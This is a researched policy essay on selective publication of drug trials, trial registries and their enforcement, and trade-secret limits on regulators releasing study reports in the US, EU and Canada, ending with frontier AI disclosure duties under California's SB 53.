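Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. But for a long time it could choose which results to show doctors. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues studied how this choice had affected what doctors read. They took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, from the FDA's files and searched the medical journals for each trial.

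The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the main measure the company had chosen in advance. Journals published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in papers that made the drug look effective, and three were reported as failures. A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have counted 48 successes, or 94%.

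Leaving out unfavorable trials exaggerates how well a drug works, even if every published number is accurate. Researchers often express a drug's benefit over a placebo as an effect size, measured in standard deviations of patients' scores. Suppose a company runs eight trials of equal size. Four find an effect size of 0.5 and four find 0.1, so the average is 0.3. If the company publishes the four trials with the larger effect and only one of the others, the published average is (4 × 0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 5, or 0.42. That is 40% too high, and readers cannot correct it unless they know the other three trials exist.

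Researchers can also make a failed trial look successful by changing its main outcome after seeing the data. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure. If a trial uses ten unrelated measures, the chance that it appears to help on at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

In Turner's data, the average effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the journals overstated the benefit by about a third. The drugs still beat a placebo, but selective publication had inflated the results of some much more than others. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, using the FDA's data instead of the journals' reduced the estimated effect by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and by 41% for nefazodone. A doctor who relied on the journals to compare the two could easily have misjudged which worked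 better.

The FDA had a more accurate picture because it receives each trial's plan before the trial begins. A company therefore can't easily hide a trial from the agency or change the trial's main outcome (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*). But most doctors read journals rather than FDA reviews, so they didn't benefit from what the regulator knew.

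### From a lawsuit to a law

Congress had already created a public registry through the FDA Modernization Act of 1997, which required researchers to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first.

A New York lawsuit made hidden trials a political issue. In June 2004 the state's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline over paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil. He alleged that the company had published only one of at least five studies in children and teenagers, and had held back results suggesting that the drug did not work for them and might increase suicidal thinking. The company denied wrongdoing but settled that August for $2.5 million and agreed to publish summaries of its trials. The FDA had not approved paroxetine for children, but doctors could still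 legally prescribe it to them, and had to decide whether to do so without seeing the failed studies.

In September 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that, from 2005, researchers would have to register a trial before enrolling the first patient if they wanted to publish it in one of these journals. The number of registered trials rose by 73% over five months in 2005.

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 extended the legal duty to register to most drug trials beyond the earliest stage and added a duty to post results. Researchers disagreed about which trials it covered until the government issued a detailed rule, in force since 18 January 2017. They must now register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post a summary of the results within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. Companies seeking approval for a new drug or a new use can get extra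 time to post results. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* describes a federal court ruling of February 2020 that extended the duty to trials from 2007 to 2017.

European sponsors (the companies or institutions responsible for a trial) must post results on a European register, normally within 12 months of the trial's end, or within six months for trials in children. *Exploring the publication gap in pediatric randomized clinical trials* notes that a newer regulation also requires a summary for the general public.

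These laws leave out a lot of research. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), written partly by senior FDA officials, estimates that the American duty covers fewer than 15% of studies registered since the 2017 rule took effect. The rest include studies that only observe patients, trials of behavioural treatments and the earliest drug trials. Thirty British universities had 1,468 trials without results on the American registry in October 2020, and the law clearly applied to only four of those trials.

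### Did registration change what doctors could read?

One study of heart trials seems to show that registration had a large effect. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

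Kaplan and Irvin tested some other explanations for the fall. Trials used a placebo about as often in both periods, so a switch to tougher comparisons probably didn't cause it. They also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have looked successful, not far below the earlier rate.

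But researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones, so the study cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care was improving, which made it harder for a new treatment to add further benefit. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

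Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of them must have registered partway through. Registering late could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it could not have influenced how they designed the trials. The institute's large trials were also nearly always published in journals, so the study offers little evidence on whether companies stopped hiding bad results.

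The later study by Turner and colleagues is better evidence on companies. They repeated the 2008 comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Journals also accurately reported seven of the other 15 (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The 11% is four of 37 trials, one more than in the 2008 study.) Selective publication still exaggerated the average effect size, but by 0.05 instead of 0.10.

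The other eight trials show that companies could still hide a failure. Six never appeared in a journal, including five of vilazodone, whose effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's files. The remaining two were failed trials of desvenlafaxine, published in a single paper. Combining them and changing how patients who dropped out were handled produced a significant result. The separate failures appeared only on the fifth page of the results.

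Registration seems to have made a difference here. None of the six unpublished trials has a registry number in Turner and colleagues' list. Eight of the failed trials have one, and all eight were published in a journal, although two appeared only in the misleading combined paper. The unregistered trials were probably older, from a time when companies hid failures more often, so registration may not fully explain the difference. Lawsuits and bad publicity had also made antidepressant makers more careful.

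A wider study of drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions found a similar improvement. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) compared trials that came under the 2007 act with earlier ones. Among unsuccessful trials, 17 of 29 from before the act were unpublished or had misleading papers, compared with one of six afterwards. The second group is small, and all the trials had been used by companies to support an approval, so they tend to be the more successful ones.

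### Late, missing and switched results

Many researchers did not post results as required. In *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015), Anderson and colleagues identified 13,327 trials that the 2007 act probably covered and that ended between 2008 and August 2012. Only 13.4% had results on the registry within a year of ending, and 38.3% had them by September 2013. The one-year rate was 17% for industry and 5.7% for universities and other institutions outside the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, according to Duke Health. These figures understate companies' compliance, because 45% of the industry trials in a sample the researchers checked did not have to report.

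The 2017 rule made a fairer count possible. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found 4,209 trials with results due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted 40.9% on time and 63.8% at some point, leaving 1,523 trials with no results. The median trial took 424 days to report, only 59 days over the limit. But the proportion that met the deadline had stopped rising in mid-2018.

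Companies posted results on time more often than universities, and sponsors with many trials did so much more often than those with few. A large drug company can employ staff to deal with the registry, while a hospital doctor running one trial may not know the rules. US government bodies did worst, posting results on time for only 31.4% of the trials they sponsored. Disorganization therefore probably explains many missing results, though these mislead doctors just as much as results hidden on purpose.

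Europe had a wider gap between companies and universities. In *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) checked 7,274 trials whose results were due and found that 49.5% had reported them. The rate was 68% for commercial sponsors and 11% for non-commercial sponsors.

More recent American figures are somewhat better. In April 2026 the FDA said that 29.6% of the trials the law very probably covered had no reported results. That means about 70% had them, compared with 64% in 2019. But King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the agency did not say which years it examined, so the improvement may not be real. The 70% also includes any results that were reported late.

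Papers can also report different outcomes from the ones researchers promised to measure. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared every trial published in five leading medical journals over several months with its registry entry or original plan. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that, across 67 trials, the papers left out 354 promised outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so, or more than five of each per trial on average.

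Most of the switching involved secondary outcomes, which matter less than the main one. On average, papers correctly reported 76% of main outcomes and 55% of secondary ones. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change a plan, so not every change was an attempt to deceive. But they are supposed to tell readers about the change so that readers can judge the reason for it.

The COMPare team wrote to the journals about 58 trials. All five journals had endorsed guidelines against undisclosed changes, but they published only 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days. According to Goldacre and colleagues' companion paper, some researchers replied that it was acceptable to settle the outcomes after a trial had started. The journals required registration for publication, but they evidently didn't make sure that papers matched the registry.

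### Why nobody has paid a fine

In 2019, the maximum fine was $12,103 a day for each trial, so a sponsor 100 days late on one trial could have owed about $1.2 million. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion by September of that year.

The FDA first sends the sponsor a pre-notice, a letter that describes a possible breach and asks the sponsor to fix it. If the sponsor does not, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and if the results are still missing 30 days later, it can seek a fine. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counts 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight formal notices by July 2026, none dated 2025, and no fines.

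Califf and colleagues argue that these letters have been very effective for the trials they concerned. The FDA has to establish that the law covers a trial before it can act, which may require non-public information. Some sponsors have also gone out of business. Califf and colleagues also worry that too much attention to the FDA distracts universities and companies from their own responsibilities.

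Few pre-notices led to a formal notice, so the letters plausibly work, which is a reason to send many more of them. In 2026 the FDA listed more than 3,000 trials that appeared to be missing required results. At its average rate since 2013 of about 18 pre-notices a year, it would need more than 160 years to send one for each trial.

The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines had asked the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors that ignored a formal notice. In its reply, the FDA (2024) did not commit to either. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to make its pre-notices public but declined to promise fines, citing its discretion over enforcement.

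The FDA has been more active in 2026. On 30 March it asked more than 2,200 companies and researchers to post missing results voluntarily. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results and said they had an ethical duty to publish them whatever the effect on their share price. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* notes that he has since left the agency.

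Enforcement has continued since Makary left. In October the FDA sent formal notices to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The FDA had earlier written to Duchesnay about a trial that tested Diclegis, a treatment for nausea in pregnancy, in pregnant adolescents. If the companies do not respond adequately, the FDA will have to decide whether to issue its first fine.

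### What got researchers to comply

The journals' rule of 2005 seems to have worked fastest. Researchers need publications for their careers and companies need them to persuade doctors, so being shut out of the leading journals was a serious threat. Editors could apply the rule by asking for a registry number, without an investigation or a court case. But the rule helped less with results, because journals can't reject a failed trial that a company never submits. Turner and colleagues add that many journals that support the policy still publish trials registered late or not at all.

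Funders can reach some trials that journals miss. Since 2017 the NIH has required the trials it funds to register and post results, including many that the law does not cover, and it can withhold money from researchers who don't comply. But the US health department's inspector general examined 72 NIH-funded trials and reported in 2022 that about half had missed the deadline for posting results. Like the FDA, the NIH had been reluctant to use its strong penalty, and it had continued to fund researchers who had not reported.

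The FDA does not publicly track who complies, so the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford built a website that does. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* names each sponsor, lists its overdue trials and estimates the fines the government could have imposed. The institute was still updating the site in November 2026. Naming sponsors costs little and may embarrass a university or company into posting old results. But on-time reporting stopped improving in the months after the site launched in early 2018, which suggests that publicity alone was not enough.

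Companies have a better record on studies that the FDA asks for when it approves a drug. They had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and published most of the results, according to RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 summary of research in *JAMA Network Open*. The FDA had asked for each study individually, so it knew which ones were missing. The companies also still needed the agency's goodwill, which a university researcher with one finished trial may not need.

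### Committing to a test in advance

Researchers who register a trial commit to a test and a measure of success before they know the result, whereas banks and nuclear operators mostly disclose things that have already happened. This makes it much easier for outsiders to notice when results are missing. If a registry shows that a company finished a trial three years ago and has posted no results, they know that it should have some and can ask for them.

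Registration also lets outsiders see when researchers have changed the main outcome, but only if the original entry is specific. An entry such as "improvement in depression" lets researchers choose a favourable scale later, so the entry needs to name the scale and when the change in score will be measured, such as after eight weeks. Someone also has to take the time to compare the entry with the paper.

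A company could comply perfectly with registration rules and still choose the wrong measure. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack patients because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which can be a warning of sudden death. One of the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, measured deaths and cardiac arrests and found that the drugs increased them. If a company had registered a trial that measured only heartbeats, it could have followed its registered plan, reported a success and still misled doctors about whether the drugs saved lives. An AI developer could likewise register a safety test in advance but choose the wrong measure.

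A company can also avoid a bad result by not running the trial, or make success more likely by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a rival drug. An expert may spot the low dose in a registry entry, but the registry has no record of a trial that nobody ran. Registries publish summaries, which can't show that the underlying data are genuine. Checking a summary properly requires the full study report that regulators receive.

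Some journals try to remove the temptation to hide failures by accepting papers before the results exist. In this format, called Registered Reports, reviewers judge the question and the method, and the journal agrees to publish whatever the researchers find. More than 300 journals offered it by late 2021, but few major medical journals did. It would not help if a company never submitted its plan to a journal.

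When the FDA decides whether to approve a drug, it can refuse if the drug does not meet the outcome measure the company chose in advance. The agency rarely has that leverage over trials of drugs that are already on the market or that a company has abandoned. There it relies mainly on letters and on fines that it has so far been unwilling to impose.

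## How do regulators protect trade secrets when they open company files?

Regulators hold the full study reports that would let outsiders check a drug company's summary of its trial. American agencies release these reports mainly when someone asks for them, and can black out information the company has kept private if releasing it would hurt the company commercially. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new medicines for the European Union, publishes the reports on its own initiative and has refused most of the redactions that companies proposed. Outsiders learn far more under the European system, and there is little evidence that it has harmed companies much.

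### What counts as confidential in the United States

Since 1967 the Freedom of Information Act has let anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The Act has nine exemptions, including one for bank examination reports. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that an outsider gave the government. Varadarajan (2024) notes that if only part of a document is exempt, the agency must release the rest where it can reasonably separate the two.

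Courts define a trade secret narrowly under this law. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, it has to be something like a formula or process for making a product. This covers a drug's formula but not an airbag's performance. A company that wants to keep a safety result secret therefore usually has to argue that the result is confidential, and courts have changed how they define that term.

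In *National Parks v. Morton* (1974), a conservation group wanted the accounts of businesses that operated in national parks. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, held that information was confidential if its release was likely either to make it harder for the government to get such information in future or to cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position. The businesses were required to give the Park Service their accounts, so release would not stop the government from getting them. The remaining question was whether release would harm the businesses' competitive position.

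The D.C. Circuit narrowed its 1974 test in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), a case about safety reports that INPO gave the NRC in confidence. By seven votes to four, the judges kept the test for information that companies have to provide. But information that a company volunteers is confidential if the company would not customarily publish it, with no need to show harm. The majority reasoned that companies that volunteer information can stop cooperating.

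The NRC had the power to require the INPO reports but had not used it, and the court held that an unused power did not make their submission compulsory. The Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993) adds that documents required for a voluntary activity are not themselves voluntary submissions. Nobody has to apply for a licence, for example, but an applicant has to send the documents that the agency demands. A regulator that requested information could therefore promise more secrecy than one that ordered companies to provide it. The campaign group that brought the case warned that agencies and companies could use this to keep information from the public. The majority replied that the Act does not oblige an agency to collect information in the way that would make the most of it public.

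In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop received from the government's food-aid programme. The Court gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. It held that commercial information qualifies at least where its owner "customarily and actually" treats it as private and the government has promised to keep it so, but it did not decide whether the promise is essential. Justice Stephen Breyer would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business, according to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

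The ruling made secrecy much easier to justify, because most companies treat most of their internal documents as private. But the Court did not consider a reform that Congress passed in 2016, because the newspaper had made its request before then. Under the reform, which applies to requests made after 30 June 2016, an agency must release even exempt information unless it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or another law forbids release.

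### How much harm is enough?

The leading case on the 2016 duty concerned Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Its maker, Sarepta, relied on two studies of the same 12 patients. The FDA staff who reviewed the application unanimously recommended against approval, but a senior official overruled them and the FDA approved the drug in September 2016. That December, Charles Seife, a journalism professor, asked the FDA for the files.

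Seife had to sue to get them. The FDA then released about 45,000 pages, but blacked out parts of the study reports after several rounds of discussion with Sarepta.

In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the government argued that Exemption 4 protects secrecy itself, so any release does harm. The Second Circuit rejected this argument because it would have made the 2016 duty meaningless. The court held that the exemption protects the company's commercial or financial interests, so an agency has to explain how release would damage them. But the court also rejected Seife's argument that the agency must show a measurable loss of economic value.

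Sarepta's evidence met this standard easily. One of its executives described how rivals could use the reports to design their own studies, take shortcuts or predict what Sarepta would do next. Seife's own expert, the former FDA official Peter Lurie, conceded that the results had a "small incremental value to competitors". The court counted this in Sarepta's favor and ruled that the Act has no exception for information that would benefit public health.

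So even a small commercial harm can justify secrecy, however useful the information would be to patients. The FDA could withhold information even if releasing it would cost a company $10,000 and save patients $10 million on a drug that doesn't work for them. This is a serious weakness in a law meant to open government files, though Congress is responsible for it, not the court.

To see how much the tests differ, suppose a drug company gives the FDA a 100-page study report that it has always kept private, and the FDA promises to keep it confidential. Twenty pages describe a new way to measure muscle strength, which a rival could copy. The other 80 show that the drug barely works, which is embarrassing for the company but of no use to rivals.

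| Test | If the company had to provide the report | If the company volunteered it |
|---|---|---|
| *National Parks* (1974) | Withhold the method and release the results | Withhold both if release would probably discourage companies from sharing such reports |
| *Critical Mass* (1992) | Withhold the method and release the results | Withhold both |
| *Argus Leader* (2019) | Withhold both | Withhold both |
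| *Argus Leader* plus the 2016 duty | Withhold the method, and the results only if release would foreseeably hurt the company commercially | The same |

The last row leaves open whether a company can claim secrecy because bad results would put off its customers. Under the 1974 test, it could not, because the D.C. Circuit counted only harm from rivals using the information. The Second Circuit referred to commercial interests in general. If lost sales count, a company would have its best claim to secrecy when its drug works badly. The Second Circuit did not have to settle this because Sarepta's evidence was about rivals.

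The legal scholar Adira Levine, whom Varadarajan cites, thinks that the Supreme Court is broadening the Act's exemptions and will probably continue to do so. The 2016 duty limits that trend only if courts demand more than a plausible claim about competitors.

### Publication by default in Europe

EMA also used to treat trial reports as commercially confidential. It changed its position after decisions, including one in November 2010, by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies (Mondaq's *Transparency of pre-clinical and clinical trial data in the EU*). At first, it released reports only on request.

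In 2014 EMA adopted Policy 0070, under which it publishes the reports without waiting for a request. The policy covers applications from January 2015 onwards, including those a company withdraws. EMA publishes the overview and summaries of the evidence, the individual study reports, and the trial plans and statistical methods. It does not publish individual patients' records.

A company sends EMA a marked copy of its reports, justifying each passage it wants blacked out as commercially confidential. EMA accepts or refuses each proposal, and the company then prepares a final version. A company that disagrees can ask a court to block release temporarily. EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025) explains that EMA then publishes the reports with only the disputed passages blacked out until the court rules on that request.

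The first reports appeared in October 2016. In the following year EMA published about 1.3 million pages from 54 applications, according to EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018). Companies proposed 454 commercial redactions, and EMA refused 76% of them. Only 134 of the published pages, or 0.01%, contained commercial redactions.

That figure excludes redactions that protect patients' privacy, which can also make a report less useful. EMA tells companies to disguise patients' case histories rather than remove them. The share of redacted pages may also be tiny partly because companies had already left sensitive material out. In Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy*, an official at the drug company Janssen advises keeping such material out of study reports. Regulators can still insist on whatever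 they need to judge a drug, but they may lose some helpful background.

EMA suspended the policy in December 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, but made an exception for Covid-19 medicines from 2020. *Policy 0070 relaunch* (Quigley, 2023) reports that EMA accepted commercial redactions in only three of 46 Covid procedures, on 21 pages in total. EMA resumed publication for medicines with new active substances that its expert committee assessed from September 2023 onward.

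In May 2025 EMA extended publication to all other new applications and to major new uses of existing medicines, but excluded generic drugs and close copies of biological ones. It published 5,370 documents from 92 procedures in 2025 (EMA's *Key figures in 2025*). The European Ombudsman's *How the European Medicines Agency ensures proactive transparency concerning clinical trial data* (2023) welcomed the relaunch. But the long gap shows that the arrangement was fragile, because Policy 0070 was EMA's own choice and EMA could set it aside when short of staff.

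Two companies had meanwhile argued before the EU's highest court that EMA should presume entire study reports to be confidential. PTC Therapeutics objected to the release of a report on Translarna, another treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and MSD to the release of toxicology studies on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, an adviser to the court, agreed with them in 2019.

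In two rulings on 22 January 2020, the Court of Justice held that EMA may examine each document individually and does not have to presume that any of them is secret. A company that objects must show how releasing particular passages would specifically and actually harm its commercial interests, and the risk must be foreseeable rather than hypothetical. Both rulings concerned requests under the EU's general access law, but they made Policy 0070 much harder to challenge as well.

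The European standard of harm seems similar to the one in *Seife*. The biggest difference is that European officials can weigh that harm against the benefit of release. In the policy's first year, EMA cited the public interest as a reason for refusing 57 proposed redactions. In the sample report above, EMA might black out some details of the measuring method but would almost certainly publish the poor results.

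### Canada and the FDA's rejection letters

Under Canadian regulations in force since 2019, most clinical information in a drug application stops being confidential once the regulator, Health Canada, makes its final decision. Health Canada then posts the information on a public portal. Information that did not support the use the company applied for stays confidential, as do test methods that only the company uses. The rules also cover higher-risk medical devices, and people can ask for files on older products.

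This is firmer than Policy 0070, because Health Canada cannot drop the duty whenever it is busy. It also makes redaction simpler, since officials only have to decide whether a passage fits one of the exceptions, not estimate how much a company would lose.

The FDA has not followed either model. In 2018 it began a pilot to publish study reports with the companies' consent, but only Janssen took part, and the FDA ended it in 2020. A company has little to gain from volunteering if its rivals can read its files without publishing their own.

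In July 2025 the FDA took the narrower step of publishing more than 200 of the letters in which it explains to a company why it won't approve a drug in its present form. Most were for products it later approved. In September it added 89 more, including some for drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. It still blacks out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

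These letters are easier to release than a company's report because Exemption 4 covers only information "obtained from a person", which excludes the FDA's own conclusions. A passage that repeats the company's data may still be exempt.

The letters also matter to investors, who used to depend on the company's account of a rejection and could rarely tell if it was misleading. In 2015 Lurie and colleagues, then at the FDA, compared 61 rejection letters with what the companies had announced. In 11 cases the company issued no press release, and the other releases covered only 14% of the points in the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients taking the drug, but only one company mentioned this.

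### What reviewers found in the Tamiflu files

The influenza drug oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, is the best-known example of what outsiders can learn from full study reports. Governments stockpiled it in case of a pandemic, and Britain spent about £424 million. One reason was a 2003 paper that combined ten company-funded trials, only two of which had appeared in journals, and reported that the drug reduced complications and hospital admissions.

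In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed this out to the Cochrane Collaboration, a network of researchers who review medical evidence. Cochrane's reviewers had relied on the paper, so they asked Roche for the underlying reports. Roche offered to share them on condition of confidentiality, then sent incomplete versions. EMA released parts of more reports in 2011, and Roche provided full versions in 2013, more than three years after the first request.

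A 2014 review by Tom Jefferson and colleagues used reports of 20 Tamiflu trials. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. The drug also caused vomiting in about one extra patient in 22. When people took it as a precaution, it reduced their chance of developing symptoms.

The full reports also showed how the trials had counted complications. Pneumonia seemed less common among people who took the drug, but mainly in trials that relied on unverified reports of it. The effect was not statistically significant in trials that used a detailed diagnostic form. A registry summary or short journal article might have given the number of pneumonia cases without showing how the trials had identified them.

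Researchers continued to disagree after the review. In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues, with funding that came from Roche, analysed individual patients' data and found that, among people with confirmed influenza, those given the drug had fewer hospital admissions. That estimate is uncertain because few patients in the trials went to hospital. Doctors also often have to prescribe before knowing whether a patient has influenza. A 2023 analysis of 15 trials by Ryan Hanula and colleagues again found no clear reduction in admissions.

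Governments therefore got a much better account of the evidence through openness, but only after they had bought the drug. That account also depended on a small group of unpaid or modestly funded people willing to read an enormous number of pages. EMA's website had about 3,600 users in its first year, which seems very few for 1.3 million pages, but one careful review can influence thousands of doctors.

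### What companies say they lose

Drug companies argue that study reports help competitors by showing which doses and measurements worked and which questions the regulator asked. A rival might also submit the published data in a country that does not protect the original company's exclusive right to use it. AbbVie made similar objections when it sued EMA in 2013 to stop the release of reports on Humira, an arthritis drug. It dropped the case in 2014 after the two sides agreed on redactions.

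EMA received 732 requests for documents in 2025, most of them from the drug industry, which is some evidence that competitors value these files. But a rival may want a file to learn how to satisfy the regulator or to avoid repeating a failed trial. These uses can benefit patients even if they disadvantage the company that submitted the file.

Direct evidence of harm is much harder to find. Companies have predicted losses in court, but there doesn't seem to be a good study measuring how much sales or research spending fell because EMA or Health Canada published a report. Such losses would be hard to detect because nobody can easily see what a rival learned from a file. Patents and exclusive rights to the data still protect a new drug after its trial reports become public, and EMA's terms bar commercial use of the reports. Companies still seek approval in Europe, which suggests that any loss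 is tolerable, though they could hardly give up such a large market.

### Who decides, and for how long?

Both systems let the company propose redactions, which makes sense because it knows what its rivals would find useful. But a company loses little by asking for too much. Half of the proposals that EMA refused in the first year covered information that was already public. In Seife's case, a judge ordered Sarepta to check its redactions for the same problem, and Seife then received unredacted copies of some pages.

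The agency therefore needs staff to check proposed redactions and a rule that requires the company to justify them. EMA's most common reason for refusing a redaction was that the company had not justified it well enough. EMA does not publish its decisions on the proposals. If it did, outsiders could see which companies habitually ask to redact too much, and future applicants would know what EMA accepts.

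American officials have a further reason to be cautious. Under the Trade Secrets Act, an official who releases a company's secrets without legal authority can go to prison, while one who withholds too much risks only losing a lawsuit. Officials who are unsure will sensibly side with the company. A clear duty to publish therefore protects officials as well as readers.

EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade body, wanted the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to explain what a company could do if the agency refused to keep information confidential. This was reasonable, because a court cannot make information secret again once it is on a website. EMA handles the problem fairly well by publishing everything except the disputed lines.

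Secrecy also needs an end date. In Canada it ends when the regulator decides on the drug, and the EMA publishes within months of its decision. Until then, a company has no drug to sell and may have a lead of several years to protect. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act sets no end date, so a ten-year-old study that may be no use to competitors stays in the FDA's files until someone requests it and the agency reconsiders.

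### When release would be dangerous

All these rules depend on whether publication would harm the company, but publication can also endanger the public without harming the company. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a resident of Washington State asked for maps showing how far the damage would spread if explosives at a local naval base blew up. The Navy withheld the maps under an exemption for internal personnel rules because it feared they would help an attacker. The Supreme Court ruled that this exemption did not apply, and told the government to rely on other exemptions or ask Congress for a new one. Exemption 4 would not have covered the maps, because they were neither commercial nor a company's.

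Nuclear regulators have long treated trade secrets and security information as separate grounds for withholding records. When the NRC refuses a request, its reply form lists trade secrets under Exemption 4, but puts nuclear weapons data and plant security details under Exemption 3, which covers information that another law requires an agency to withhold. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC also became more careful about what it published voluntarily, as its *Report on Public Disclosure of Security-Related Information* describes.

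A redaction process built for trade secrets can fail to keep dangerous information from being published. A company can agree to publish its own secrets, but it has no right to accept a danger on other people's behalf. It also might not propose redacting a dangerous passage that has no commercial value. The European Medicines Agency's redaction labels cover commercial secrets and personal data, so a reviewer who noticed such a passage would have to use some other power to withhold it. Commercial secrets tend to lose value with age, while instructions for making a pathogen may become more dangerous as laboratory equipment gets cheaper.

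Companies can also exaggerate the danger of disclosure to hide something embarrassing. A drug company's rival can tell a court that a supposed trade secret is common knowledge, but few outsiders can judge a security claim without seeing the withheld passage. This is especially awkward for AI developers, whose redacted safety reports may contain both trade secrets and security-sensitive information. For nuclear plant security, Congress created a separate category called Safeguards Information, which the NRC shows only to outsiders who are trustworthy and need it for their work. This allows an independent expert to check a sensitive claim without making the information public.

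## What must frontier AI developers disclose today, and to whom?

Large frontier AI developers must publish a safety policy and a report on each new model. They must also confidentially tell governments about the worst incidents and some risks from models they use internally. As of December 2026, these duties come mainly from a California law and the European Union's AI Act. Similar laws in New York and Illinois start to apply in January 2027. Congress has passed no equivalent, so the federal government relies on voluntary promises and investigations.

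### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, replaced a tougher bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, its "trust, but verify" approach came from experts Newsom had asked for advice. Companies decide how to manage the risks but must disclose what they decided.

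SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Computing power is a crude measure of danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, pointed out that DeepSeek's then-latest models fell below the threshold, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack than similar American models. A California department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions.

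A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does if the model could, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

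The developer sets its own danger thresholds but can be fined for breaking its framework, so it has a reason to promise little or to promise vaguely. Similarly, a researcher who registers "improvement in depression" as a trial outcome can choose a favourable scale later.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in the "system card" that most developers already publish. It doesn't have to publish the full test results.

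Companies don't have to publish reports on models they use only internally. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer chooses another "reasonable" schedule.

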